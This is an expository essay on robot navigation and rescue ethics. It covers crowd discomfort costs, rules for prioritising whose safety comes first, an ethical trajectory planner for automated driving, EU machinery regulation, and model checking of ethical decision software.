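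Robots that learn by trial and error can pick up the same dependence. In *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025), robots trained among people who avoided them succeeded 99% of the time in similar crowds, but only 50% of the time among people who ignored them. Robots trained among people who ignored them succeeded 97% of the time in those crowds and 99.9% of the time when people did make way.

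Designers should therefore train robots among people who don't yield. These robots learned without any help from the crowd and still rarely failed, which seems to conflict with Trautman's argument. The crowd's low density probably explains why. Chen and colleagues' simulated people cross a circle 8 m wide, where even ten people would be only 0.2 per square metre. In a crowd that thin, a robot can usually find a way through without people making room for it.

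A robot can also need less help if it chooses its route earlier. *Finding the Easy Way Through* (Probst, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) splits planning into two stages. In one, the robot looks well ahead for gaps and channels in the crowd. In the other, it works out how it and the next person it meets can avoid each other.

### Five people and one person alone

Even when the robot can get through, its software has to decide whom it passes closely. Many planners give each person a discomfort cost and add up the costs. Suppose five people stand close together, one person stands 6 m from them, and the robot passes between. Each person's discomfort when the robot is *d* metres away is:

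*u(d) = e^(−d²/(2 × 1.5²))*

This is a Gaussian, or bell curve, with a width of 1.5 m. Discomfort is 0.41 at 2 m and 0.14 at 3 m.

If the robot passes *x* metres from the group, total discomfort is *5u(x) + u(6 − x)*. Halfway between the group and the lone person, each person's discomfort is 0.14 and the total is 0.81. Moving towards the lone person helps five people and bothers one, so the total keeps falling until it reaches 0.54, when the robot is 3.8 m from the group and 2.2 m from the lone person. The lone person's discomfort is then 0.34, almost nine times each group member's 0.04. If the group had twenty members, the robot would pass about 1.4 m from the lone person.

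Equal weights kept the robot with the larger group when it was choosing where to stand guard, but they send it towards the person standing alone when it is passing through a crowd. The same person can therefore get less protection from the robot and more disturbance.

A defender of equal weights could reply that the lower total is worth having, and that everyone is sometimes in a group and sometimes alone. This reply is good for passers-by in a station, whose positions change constantly, but weaker for a receptionist who sits alone at a desk all day while the robot passes every few minutes.

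### A limit for each person

A designer can protect the lone person by limiting the discomfort the robot may cause any one person. To see the drawback, suppose the robot travels at 1.5 metres a second from 10 m before the gap to 10 m beyond it. Its start and goal both lie on the line with the lowest total discomfort, so without a limit it goes straight.

| Limit on anyone's discomfort | Nearest distance to group | Nearest distance to lone person | Discomfort of each group member | Discomfort of lone person | Extra travel time |
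|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 m | 2.2 m | 0.04 | 0.34 | None |
| 0.20 | 3.3 m | 2.7 m | 0.09 | 0.20 | Under 0.1 s |
| 0.10 | 8.4 m | 3.2 m | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.9 s |

A limit of 0.20 reduces the lone person's discomfort by about two fifths and adds almost no time. Total discomfort rises from 0.54 to 0.64 because the robot passes closer to the five people.

With a limit of 0.10, the robot can't pass between the group and the lone person, because every path between them causes someone discomfort of at least about 0.135. The robot has to go around the far side of the lone person instead. This detour also has the lowest total discomfort, so a planner that put little value on travel time would choose it even without a limit. But if a wall just behind the lone person blocked the detour, the robot would stop, so a strict limit can bring back the freezing robot problem.

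The limit should also depend on why the robot is moving. A delay of 1.9 seconds hardly matters on a routine patrol, but it would use up more than a third of a five-second warning. In an emergency, the designer could relax the limit using the same test as for entering someone's personal space, weighing the harm the robot might prevent against the drawbacks of entering that space.

### What learned attention weights mean

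Some planners learn how much to take account of each person. Chen and colleagues trained one by reinforcement learning, and it chooses an action as follows:

1. For each person, a neural network combines their position and velocity with the robot's own state and a small map of the people around them.
2. A second network compares the result with the average for the whole crowd and gives the person an attention score, *αᵢ*.
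3. The software converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one, using the formula *e^(αᵢ) / (e^(α₁) + … + e^(αₙ))*. It then uses these weights to combine the information about everyone into one summary.
4. From this summary, another network estimates how much reward the robot can expect, and the robot takes the action with the best prospects.

In one crowded scene, the planner gave the highest weight to the person most likely to come closest to the robot in the next few steps, ahead of the person nearest at that moment. It gave a low weight to someone who was fairly close but walking away. With the full version of the planner, the robot reached its goal without a collision in all 500 tests with people who ignored it.

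These attention weights set how much the information about each person contributes to the estimate of future reward, unlike the *w*s in a cost function, which set how much harm to each person counts. A high attention weight may lead the robot to keep well clear of someone or to time its path to pass just in front of them.

The reward determines what the weights are useful for. Chen and colleagues' robot gets 1 for reaching its goal and loses 0.25 for a collision. It also loses up to 0.1 at each time step when it is less than 20 cm from the nearest person. Only the nearest person affects this penalty, so it is the same whether the robot comes within 10 cm of five people or one. It is also the same whether the nearest person is an athlete or someone with a walking frame. A frail person sitting beside the robot's route may get little attention because they are unlikely to affect its progress.

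Better sensing alone does not make a robot give vulnerable people more room. Bao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robot Visual Navigation in Crowds via Intention-Aware Scene Representations*, give the robot the positions of 17 joints on each person's body, so it can learn from posture whether someone is about to turn. Posture might also reveal that someone is unsteady. But the reward covers only progress, arrival, collisions and the distance to the nearest person or obstacle, so the robot gets the same penalty for being half a metre from an unsteady person as for being half a metre from a wall. To protect vulnerable people better, a designer would have to add the extra room to the reward or set it as a separate limit.

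### Crowds in which only some people cooperate

In real crowds, only some people make way for a robot. In *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a planner to infer who will make way from people's recent movements, and to choose how far ahead to plan. They compared it with GST-RL, an earlier planner that predicts pedestrians' paths, in 250 simulated runs for each of three crowds of 20 people.

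| People who react to the robot | Planner | Reached goal | Collided | Average travel time | Time spent too close to someone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | Shi and colleagues | 87.6% | 11.6% | 11.0 s | 25.8% |
| 0 of 20 | GST-RL | 82.8% | 10.0% | 13.8 s | 12.5% |
| 5 of 20 | Shi and colleagues | 92.0% | 7.2% | 10.3 s | 23.3% |
| 5 of 20 | GST-RL | 84.8% | 7.2% | 13.3 s | 12.1% |
| 10 of 20 | Shi and colleagues | 96.4% | 2.8% | 9.9 s | 20.4% |
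| 10 of 20 | GST-RL | 89.6% | 5.6% | 12.4 s | 11.5% |

The new planner reached its goal more often and more quickly, but the robot spent about twice as much of its time too close to someone. The evidence that the planner is safer is weak. In the crowd where half the people reacted, it had 7 collisions against GST-RL's 14, a difference that could be due to chance. When nobody reacted, it had 29 collisions against 25.

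The planner adds up a Gaussian penalty for each person, as in the example of the five and the one, but makes the curve narrower for people it classes as cooperative, so it can bring the robot closer to those who make way for it. This saves time and may be safe, since they are already avoiding the robot. But considerate people get less room, and the software may class someone who steps aside out of fear as cooperative. The figures for time spent too close to people don't show who those people were.

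### Learned preferences and adjustable manners

Another way to set the reward is to learn it from comparisons. People usually look at pairs of short movements and say which they prefer, and software fits a reward to their answers. *SPLC* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the people with a fixed rule, which ranks a movement without a collision above one with a collision. If the two tie on collisions, the rule ranks the one that makes more progress towards the goal higher.

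The rule also measures how often the robot enters a danger zone around someone, but this only adjusts the strength of the preference. The movement that makes more progress starts with a score of 0.7 out of 1, and danger can lower the score by at most 0.1, so that movement always wins, however much closer it brings the robot to people.

Chen, Fu and colleagues used the learned reward to train robots with three reinforcement-learning methods and tested each in 500 simulated cases. The robots reached their goals in 94.6%, 95.4% and 90.6% of cases. With a reward learned from human judgments, the figures were 93.2%, 82.6% and 62.2%. Robots trained with the automatic rule reached their goals more often, but the tests didn't measure whether people preferred their behaviour. The simulated crowd was also far sparser than the one in the cafeteria, with only six people in a circle 8 m wide.

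*SoGuDiff* (Schaible, Ji and colleagues, 2026) lets an operator adjust how a robot behaves around people without retraining it. Four settings control how much room it gives people, which side it passes on, how readily it yields and how much it avoids splitting groups. In 500 simulated scenes with up to ten people who ignored the robot, it reached its goal 99% of the time on neutral settings, with no collisions. When Schaible and colleagues retrained Chen, Liu and colleagues' attention planner on the same kind of scenes, it succeeded 96% of the time. ORCA, with an added safety margin, succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 43% in the 2018 tests. Success rates from different sets of scenes are therefore a poor basis for choosing a planner.

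In a second set of 500 scenes, which included corridors and walking groups, raising the room setting from lowest to highest increased the robot's average distance from the nearest person from 2.27 m to 3.28 m. The share of runs in which it ran out of time rose from 0% to 5%. Raising the group setting cut the time it spent between people walking together from 20% to 7.5% without lowering its success rate. The slower planner that had produced the training examples cut this to 1% but ran out of time in 26% of runs.

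Avoiding groups can also make a robot pass closer to people walking alone. In the example of the five and the one, an extra penalty for disturbing the group would push the robot's path still closer to the lone person. A designer who raises this penalty should therefore check how much room the robot leaves people walking alone and, if that room is shrinking, limit how close the robot may come to any one person.

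## How to decide whose safety comes first

Even with a limit on what it may do to any one person, a robot needs a priority rule to decide whom to help. Suppose it can reach only one end of a building in time. Eight people at one end each face a 10% risk of serious injury, which the robot can cut to 5%. One person at the other end faces a 40% risk, which it can cut to 10%. The injury would be equally bad for any of the nine. The main candidate rules lead to different choices in this case.

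### Total harm and greatest risk

If the rule is to prevent the most expected harm, the robot goes to the eight, because helping them prevents 8 × 0.05 = 0.40 injuries on average, against 0.30 for the one. The best argument for this rule is that people would choose it if they didn't know which of the nine they would be, since their average risk would be 8.9% if the robot helped the eight and 10% if it helped the one. The person at the far end can reply that they do know where they are, and that the rule gives up 30 percentage points of their safety so that eight others can gain 5 each.

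A minimax rule minimizes the greatest risk that anyone still faces after the robot acts. That risk is 40% if the robot helps the eight and 10% if it helps the one, so the robot goes to the one, and all nine people then face a 10% risk. Defenders of this rule compare people one at a time. Each of the eight would lose 5 points of safety and the one would lose 30, so nobody in the group has as strong a claim. But the robot would still go to the one if the group had 800 people, preventing 0.3 injuries on average instead of 40. It would also go to the one if it could cut that person's risk only from 40% to 39%.

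One compromise is to give extra weight to the worse off, for example by squaring each person's risk before adding the risks up. A cut in a high risk then counts for more than an equal cut in a low one. Helping the one person lowers the sum of squares by 0.4² − 0.1² = 0.15. Helping the group lowers it by 0.1² − 0.05² = 0.0075 per person, or 0.06 for eight people. The robot therefore goes to the one person, and would do so for any group smaller than 20. At 20 people, the two options tie.

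Squaring is only one way to give more weight to the worse off, and that aim doesn't determine which exponent a designer should use. Without squaring, the options tie when the group has six people. If the software cubes each risk instead, they tie at 72. With an exponent of about 1.25, they almost exactly tie at eight.

Another objection is that risk shouldn't be weighted at all. Helping the one person leads to 0.90 injuries on average instead of 0.80, and an injured person is just as badly off whether their risk beforehand was 5% or 40%. A defender of squared risk has to argue that leaving one person with so much of the danger is so unfair that avoiding it justifies more injuries overall.

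### Drawing lots

In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) argued that a difference in the number of people saved does not matter in itself. In his central case, a rescuer has enough of a drug to save either David, who needs all of it, or five strangers, who need a fifth each. Taurek said he would toss a coin, which gives all six people the same chance, but he did not claim that every rescuer must do the same.

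In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) examined a case from Taurek in which we can save either X's life or Y's arm. Taurek argued that Y would be allowed to save his own arm and that our obligations in this case can't differ from Y's, so we have no duty to save X's life instead of Y's arm. Parfit asked whether some difference between us and Y could give us different obligations. For a robot, one obvious difference is that it has no arm or life of its own at stake. Even if people may put themselves first, that permission doesn't extend to a machine that serves all of them.

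Another objection concerns consistency. Suppose a rescuer can save either Able and Baker or Charlie. If saving Able alone is as good as saving Charlie, and saving Able and Baker is better than saving Able alone, then saving the pair should be better than saving Charlie. Notes from Pomona College suggest Taurek would answer that the value of people doesn't add up as the value of objects does, so the arithmetic doesn't apply. Cohen argues in *Don't Count on Taurek* (2014) that Taurek's view still leads to inconsistent choices. That would be a practical fault in a robot because its operators need to predict what it will do.

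Lawlor argues in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* that numbers count, but that it doesn't follow that we should always save the greater number. One rule that fits this position is a lottery weighted by numbers. Each of the nine people holds one ticket, and the robot goes to whichever end the winner is at. The group of eight then has an eight-in-nine chance of help.

| Rule | Chance that the robot helps the one | Average risk for each of the eight | Average risk for the one | Expected injuries |
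|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most harm prevented | 0 | 5% | 40% | 0.80 |
| Lottery weighted by numbers | 1 in 9 | 5.6% | 36.7% | 0.81 |
| Even lottery | 1 in 2 | 7.5% | 25% | 0.85 |
| Smallest greatest risk, or squared risk | 1 | 10% | 10% | 0.90 |

The even lottery gives everyone the same chance of help, but not the same safety, because winning makes the one person 30 points safer and each of the eight only 5 points safer. This difference didn't arise in Taurek's case, because David and the five strangers all stood to lose their lives. The weighted lottery leads to only 0.01 more injuries than always helping the eight, but it gives the one person little more than a token chance of help.

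Lotteries make more sense when the same people face the same choice every day, because repeated draws spread the protection among them. A rota would spread it more evenly, although an attacker could learn the pattern. In each emergency the robot must draw only once, so that it doesn't switch back and forth between people.

### Special duties and fault

The rules so far treat the nine people as strangers to the robot. But if the one is a patient whose hospital has assigned them the robot, they may have relied on that promise and gone without other protection. This is the best argument for special duties, and it also applies to a client who has hired a guard or a child in a school's care. Such a duty can leave others at greater risk. Suppose the robot can cut its client's risk from 10% to 5% or a stranger's from 40% to 10%. It will choose the client only if its designer gives the client's safety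 more than six times the weight of the stranger's. If many designers did this, protection would go to whoever could pay for it.

A designer could also give less weight to the safety of people who created the danger. If the eight had climbed over a barrier, a discount of more than a quarter would send the robot to the one, because 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30. People who knowingly take a risk arguably have a weaker claim than the people they endanger, and the discount might deter recklessness. But a robot with a few seconds to act can rarely find out why someone is in danger.

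A robot can also respect a risky choice without punishing the person for it. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a robot helping in someone's home could check that a smoker understands the dangers and then let them smoke. That doesn't mean the robot should help the smoker last if the house catches fire.

### A planner that combines several principles

Automated driving has a working example of such a combination. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe software meant to distribute risk fairly among road users. At each time step, it does the following:

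1. It generates many possible paths for the car and estimates the risk that each path creates for every road user.
2. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity. A path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk drops to a lower level.
3. It scores the paths in the highest level that contains any.
4. It sends the car along the lowest-scoring path, then plans again.

The maximum is a soft limit. A car behind a cyclist can't overtake if overtaking would exceed it, because staying behind is a valid alternative. If no valid path exists, the software ignores comfort and travel time and chooses by risk alone.

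Risk here is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. Harm depends mainly on how much the collision changes a person's speed. For road users A and B with masses *m* and speeds *v*, meeting at an angle *α*, the change for A is:

*Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2v_A v_B cos α)*

If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres a second hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian's speed changes by 9.5 metres a second and the car's by 0.5. The software converts each change in speed into a probability of serious injury using curves fitted to American crash records, with one curve for people in vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists. The software does not account for age, gender or other personal characteristics.

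The risk part of the score combines four principles:

*J = w₁B + w₂E + w₃M − w₁F*

- *B* is the average risk across all road users.
- *E* is the average difference in risk between any two of them.
- *M* is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power that the designer chooses.
- *F* adds up each person's risk multiplied by *rᵢ*, their share of responsibility for it, which runs from 0 to just under 1.

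The preprint repeats *B* in the last position of the formula, but the text makes clear that *F* belongs there.

We can apply this score to the eight and the one. *M* is the same whichever way the robot goes, because all the possible injuries are equally bad, and *F* is zero if nobody is at fault. Helping the eight gives an average risk of 0.089. Eight of the 36 pairs of people then differ by 0.35, so *E* is 0.078. Helping the one gives an average risk of 0.10 and no differences between people. With equal weights, the score is 0.167 for helping the eight and 0.10 for helping the one, so the robot goes to the one. It would go to the eight only if *E* had less than a seventh of the weight of *B*. With equal weights, the group would need 20 people for the two choices to tie, which happens to be the same number as for squared risk.

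Equal weights work badly when there are only two people. Suppose one faces a risk of 0.05 and the other 0.40, and no path can lower the second person's risk. If the car takes a path that raises the first person's risk to 0.40, the average rises from 0.225 to 0.40, but the difference falls from 0.35 to zero. The score, which is their sum, improves from 0.575 to 0.40, although the first person is in far more danger and nobody is safer. Only the maximum acceptable risk or the terms for comfort and travel time could prevent this levelling down.

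The responsibility term is also faulty, because *B* as printed divides by the number of road users and *F* does not. With ten road users, anyone whose *rᵢ* is above 0.1 has a negative weight in *B − F*, so this part of the score improves as their danger increases. Geisslinger and colleagues gave the two terms the same weight so that the car would never endanger a responsible person without some benefit. Dividing *F* by the number of road users would achieve that.

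### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues ran the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and some written to be dangerous. They left out the responsibility principle, because the simulated traffic did not react to the car, and weighted the other principles equally. They compared the planner with a selfish version, which minimized only the car's own risk, and a standard version, which did not take risk into account.

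Most risks were close to zero under all three planners, so the comparison used the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The car faced about the same risk under the ethical planner as under the selfish one, while other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced less. Geisslinger and colleagues describe this as moving some risk from pedestrians and cyclists to the car, and say it benefits pedestrians and cyclists more than it harms the car's occupants.

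The simulated accidents gave weaker support. Total harm to pedestrians and cyclists was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, which the researchers attribute to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. This harm is a better test than the estimated risk used in the first comparison, because the ethical planner chooses its paths to reduce those estimates. On this evidence, the planner can redistribute estimated risk, but it hasn't yet been shown to reduce injuries to pedestrians and cyclists.

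Geisslinger and colleagues don't propose final weights or a figure for the maximum acceptable risk. They want a social consensus to set both, and acknowledge that countries may choose differently. They also point out that software can't easily distinguish a pedestrian who runs into the road carelessly from one fleeing an attacker. TUM (2023), the university where they developed the planner, announced road tests with a research vehicle called EDGAR and cautioned that the software can't guarantee accident-free traffic.

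Critics doubt that a single formula can settle what is fair. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) found no consensus on which ethical theory suits any particular use of machines, and no accepted way to check objectively that a machine follows one. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) argues that ethics is harder to define, measure and control than safety or travel time. It proposes a planner that can switch between the perspectives of all road users and minimize risk as seen from each. Switching would show that different actions are safest for the eight and for the one, but someone would still have to choose between them.

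### From driving to rescue

A car creates most of the danger its planner manages, and it can usually reduce that danger by slowing down. But a rescue robot finds people who are already in danger, and if it stops, the one person still faces a 40% risk.

The maximum acceptable risk therefore needs a different definition. If it covered all the risk that people still face, and the designer set it at 20%, it would send the robot to the one, because helping the eight leaves someone at 40%. The limit would then be deciding whom to rescue, which is not its purpose. For a robot, the risk cap should cover only the risk that its action adds:

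*added risk = risk if the robot takes the action − risk if it stays out of the way*

By this measure, neither option in the eight-and-one case adds any risk to anyone.

The planner also scores each person's risk along a path as its highest value at any moment. This works for a collision that lasts a fraction of a second, but it understates the risk to someone who stays in danger. A person who faces a separate 1% risk every minute for an hour has a 45% chance of harm, but the planner would still score the risk as 1%. Designers also cannot reuse the planner's harm curves, which come from car crashes, or its test of responsibility, which relies on traffic rules that have no equivalent in a hospital corridor.

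Other parts carry over well. A robot can multiply probability by harm, leave property damage out of the comparison and reject unacceptable actions before scoring the rest. The robot is property, so it should accept damage to itself if that prevents an injury.

### What law and standards already settle

Existing rules mostly limit the harm a robot may do and leave open whom it should rescue. The main international safety standard for service robots, ISO 13482, dates from 2014. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft of the next edition, covers hazards from using such robots and has a clause on their autonomous decisions and actions. A robot that never rescued anyone could still meet the draft's limits on collisions, speed and force. The draft excludes military and "public force" robots, so it would not cover police robot dogs like those at the World Cup. In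 June 2026, ISO still listed the final draft as awaiting approval.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, goes further. It applies from 20 January 2027 and excludes machines specially designed for military or police purposes, but not those for private security. Several of its requirements affect a priority rule:

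- Manufacturers must first remove hazards or minimize risks through the design itself, then add protective measures, and finally inform users of the risks that remain.
- A machine with self-evolving behaviour must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- Such a machine must record data on the decisions of its safety software, and the data must remain available for a year.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules, even while it is learning, if the change could create a hazard.
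- An autonomous mobile machine must work inside a protected enclosure, detect people nearby, or both.

A robot with a defined area could therefore break the law by leaving that area to save someone just outside it. Designers who want the robot to make such rescues must include them in its task and movement space from the start.

The regulation also allows a remote supervisor to use the supervisory function only to start or stop the machine or move it to a safe position and state. That appears to rule out using this function to tell the robot whom to rescue. A manufacturer that wants a human to make that choice would probably need to provide a separate remote-control mode, with the safeguards the regulation requires for one.

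The rules specific to AI are unfinished. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that an amendment in force since July 2026 moves the requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the EU's AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write them. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the change was proposed at short notice and long remained contentious. Until the Commission acts, the regulation's general safety requirements still apply.

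There is a clearer rule about personal characteristics, although it was written for automated driving. It is one of 20 ethical rules that a German government commission published in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (BMVI, 2017). According to a summary by iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, in an unavoidable accident software may not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. The rule also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but accepts that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

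These rules don't bind a robot in a shopping centre, but they are a sensible model for one. A school could assign its robot to its pupils because the school is responsible for them, whereas a general preference for the young would rank people by age. The ban also allows ordinary precautions, since it concerns accidents that the software can no longer avoid. A robot may give an unsteady person more room in a corridor without valuing that person's life differently from anyone else's.

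### A layered rule

A designer can apply several of these principles in sequence, so that each one limits the next:

1. Rule out any action that adds more than a set amount of risk to any person.
2. Estimate how much harm each remaining action would prevent among people within reach, and keep those that come close to the best.
3. Among these, choose the one that helps the person at greatest risk, or the person to whom the robot has a declared special duty.
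4. If there is still a tie, draw at random and keep to the result.
5. Alert a human whenever the choice is close, without waiting for an answer before acting.

Suppose "close to the best" means preventing at least 70% as much harm as the best option does. Helping the eight prevents 0.40 injuries, so the cut-off is 0.28. Helping the one prevents 0.30, which is above the cut-off, so under the third step the robot goes to that person. If the robot could cut that person's risk only from 40% to 39%, helping them would prevent just 0.01 injuries, and the second step would rule it out. This order of steps avoids the minimax rule's worst result, in which a tiny benefit to one person outweighs any benefit to others.

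Suppose the risk cap is 1%, and the robot can save eight people from almost certain death only by adding a 2% risk to a bystander. The cap forbids the rescue, which is hard to defend to the eight or their families. The case for the cap is that the bystander was safe until the robot arrived and never agreed to take part. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner relaxes its limit when no valid path exists, but that doesn't help here because staying out of the way adds no risk by definition, so the robot nearly always has a permitted option. It will stand by unless someone writes an exception for extreme cases.

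The cap must cover a person's total risk over a period of time as well as the risk from each action. If a robot takes a hundred actions that each add a 0.1% risk of harm to the same person, that person has a 9.5% chance of being harmed. The cap also needs a provision for attackers, because a robot that blocks someone with a knife adds to that person's risk. A legislature or safety regulator should set the cap, since the robot's owner gains from a looser one and bystanders bear the risk.

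**Preventable harm within reach.** Taurek would reject this step because it adds up harms to different people. A more practical objection is that who the robot can reach depends on where it is. If it always waits beside the largest group, someone who works alone will rarely be among the people it compares, however fair the comparison is. The operator should therefore use the same priority rule to choose where the robot waits.

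Adding up harms can also let a thousand bruises outweigh a death. To prevent this, the software can compare life-threatening harms first and consider lesser harms only if the life-threatening ones are equal. A public authority should set this scale of harms. The manufacturer can estimate the probabilities if someone independent checks them.

The margin in the second step lets the preference for those at greatest risk affect the robot's choice, but it also makes that choice depend on options the robot doesn't take. Suppose a third group appears, with 43 people who each face a 2% risk that the robot can cut to 1%. Helping them would prevent 0.43 injuries on average, which raises the cut-off to 0.301 and rules out helping the one person. The robot then chooses the eight over the 43 because the eight are at greater risk. The third group's arrival has switched the robot from the one person to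 the eight, even though the robot won't help that group. Scoring each option by its sum of squared risks avoids this, because an option's score doesn't depend on the other options, but the exponent is harder to explain to the public than a margin.

Operators should decide whose safety comes first, within limits set by law and after consulting the people affected, and publish their decision. The mayor of Guadalupe was open about putting police officers first, so residents could object. A paying client could come first at this stage, but no payment should raise the risk cap for anyone else.

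**The random draw.** By this stage the remaining options are equal on every ground the rule recognizes, so a draw that gives each an equal chance is enough. If six people could each gain 5 points and one person 30, weighting the draw by the number of people would favour the six, although both options prevent the same total harm. Drawing lots can hide poor measurement, because a designer may call two options equal when better sensors would show a difference. The manufacturer can choose the method, but the regulator should require a record of each draw and of the estimates that led to it.

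**Human intervention.** Some researchers would forbid machines to act alone where people disagree about what is right. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues reply in *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) that not acting is also a moral decision. Nallur adds that involving people in decisions could slow down rescue and treatment after a large accident. A supervisor who needs ten seconds to understand the scene can't improve a choice that must be made in five, but may still be blamed for it. The robot should therefore begin the rescue its rule selects, and let a human change course only while a change can still help and the commitment rule permits it.

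People can contribute more before an emergency, when they have time to argue about the cap, the margin and the preference. Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist who sat on the German commission, similarly argued in TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving* that programmers of cars should not decide who lives and who dies. Programmers will still write the code, but they should be able to trace each number in it to a person or body with the authority to choose it.

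## How to prove that the software follows the priority rule

Once an authority has approved a priority rule, someone has to show that the robot's software follows it. Engineers can run the software in many situations and look for violations, but a hundred successful runs don't rule out a failure in the next one. Model checking searches every state a program can reach to find out whether a logical property always holds. It can prove that a violation is impossible, but only under the assumptions built into the search.

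### How model checking works

A state is a complete description of the program and its surroundings at one moment. Consider the robot from the discussion of switching that tosses a coin every half second to choose between Ana and Ben. Its state consists of its position and the number of moves it has made. It starts eight moves from each of them and has time for twelve. To check that it always reaches someone in time, a model checker does the following:

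1. It lists every state that can follow the starting state, which here means one for each result of the toss.
2. It does the same for each new state, skipping any that it has already examined.
3. If the property fails, it stops and prints the sequence of moves that led there, called a counterexample.
4. If it runs out of new states, the property holds in every possible run.

Many of the 4,096 possible sequences of tosses pass through the same states, so the checker needs to examine at most 79 states. It finds counterexamples, such as a robot that alternates between Ana and Ben until time runs out. If the robot tosses the coin only once, there are 17 states and no counterexample.

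Engineers write such properties in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. □*p* means that *p* is true now and at every later moment, and ◇*p* means that *p* is true now or at some later moment. Formulas also use the usual symbols for "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→).

### Checking the rescue robot

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) applied model checking to the consequence engine from the two-person rescue experiment. They rewrote the engine in Java so that a model checker called AJPF could run it along every possible path. AJPF therefore checked an actual program, but not the one that controlled the physical robots.

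The rewritten engine uses a precedence order, which ranks types of actor by whose outcomes count first. Here humans come before the robot. The engine chooses as follows:

1. It simulates each available action and lists the outcomes for the humans and the robot.
2. It gives each outcome a severity score.
3. For each action, it adds up the scores of all the humans, and it keeps only the actions with the lowest total.
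4. Among those, it keeps the actions with the lowest score for the robot.

A separate routine then picks whichever remaining action brings the robot closest to its goal.

Under this order, no benefit to the robot can outweigh harm to a human. Among humans, though, the engine gives everyone equal weight. The original experiment scored a collision as 4 and a fall as 10, so minor collisions involving three people would total 12, and the engine would let one person fall into the hole to spare them. Comparing life-threatening harms first, as the layered rule does, would prevent this.

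Model checking needs a finite number of states, so Dennis and colleagues replaced the arena with a five-by-five grid. The hole was in the centre, and the robot and two simulated people started in a column along one side. At each step, the robot could move in a straight line to any square, and each person had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

AJPF proved that the robot always reached its goal. It could not prove that nobody ever fell into the hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a person in danger. Dennis and colleagues therefore made the program record whether each person was in danger and whether the robot had a safe path to them. They then proved this property for each person:

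*□((danger ∧ path) → □¬fallen)*

In words, if the robot ever believes that a person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it will never afterwards believe that they have fallen in. The paper prints the first closing bracket straight after *path*, which, read strictly, would limit the property to runs where both conditions hold at every moment. The accompanying text, however, describes a rule that applies whenever both conditions hold.

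### Equal rank without equal safety

Dennis and colleagues also exported the program to PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, which calculates how likely an outcome is from the chance of each step. PRISM gave very different results for the two people on the grid.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank in the precedence order | Human | Human |
| Proved safe if in danger with a clear path | Yes | Yes |
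| Probability of falling into the hole | 0 | 0.71875 |

The difference came from the starting layout and the robot's first move. The robot couldn't detect danger until the people had moved. Meanwhile, it always went to the same far corner, the closest point to its goal that it could safely reach. Whenever both people then moved towards the hole together, the hole was between the robot and person 2. The property still held for person 2 because it applies only when there is a safe path, and the robot had moved somewhere without one.

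Dennis and colleagues note that choosing randomly among equally good first moves would have changed the outcome. If the two sides of the grid mirror each other, tossing a coin between them would give each person about a 36% chance of falling in. The two people would be equally safe, but an average of 0.72 people would still fall in. To save more people, the robot would need a first move that kept a path open to both. The engine couldn't identify one because it simulated only one action ahead and nobody was in danger yet.

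The grid is too crude for the 72% to predict anything about real robots, which can't cross an arena in one step. But it shows that software can rank two people equally, and pass the same proof for both, while leaving one in far more danger. A designer who wants equal safety has to calculate each person's probability of harm from every starting layout and compare the results.

### Checking the decision rule by itself

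Dennis and colleagues also checked the engine without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four outcomes: a human or the robot falling into the hole, and a human or the robot colliding with something. AJPF explored all 65,536 resulting combinations and proved that the engine selects an action predicted to put a human in the hole only if every other action is also predicted to do so. Dennis and Fisher describe a similar proof that software for choosing between an unmanned aircraft's plans breaks an ethical principle only when all the other plans are worse.

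Giving a robot even one more plan to choose from can make such proofs take far longer. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues built a decision module for NAO humanoids using rules based on Asimov's laws, and translated its code automatically for AJPF. AJPF proved each of three properties in under a minute when the robot had two plans to choose between, which gave a model with 1,192 states. With three plans, the researchers gave up after a week.

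Checking only two options at a time can miss serious faults. Suppose a programmer implements the layered rule with pairwise comparisons, and the robot must choose between the eight people and the one from the discussion of priority, and the third group of 43. The rule ranks the one person above the eight, the eight above the 43, and the 43 above the one person. Each comparison is correct, but no option beats both of the others. Bremner and colleagues' software selects nothing when comparisons form a cycle like this, so a robot built that way would help nobody. When they tried to prove that their module always selects one of three plans, the proof failed quickly because their test environment generated inconsistent comparisons. A checker can often find a fault in a model that is too large to prove correct.

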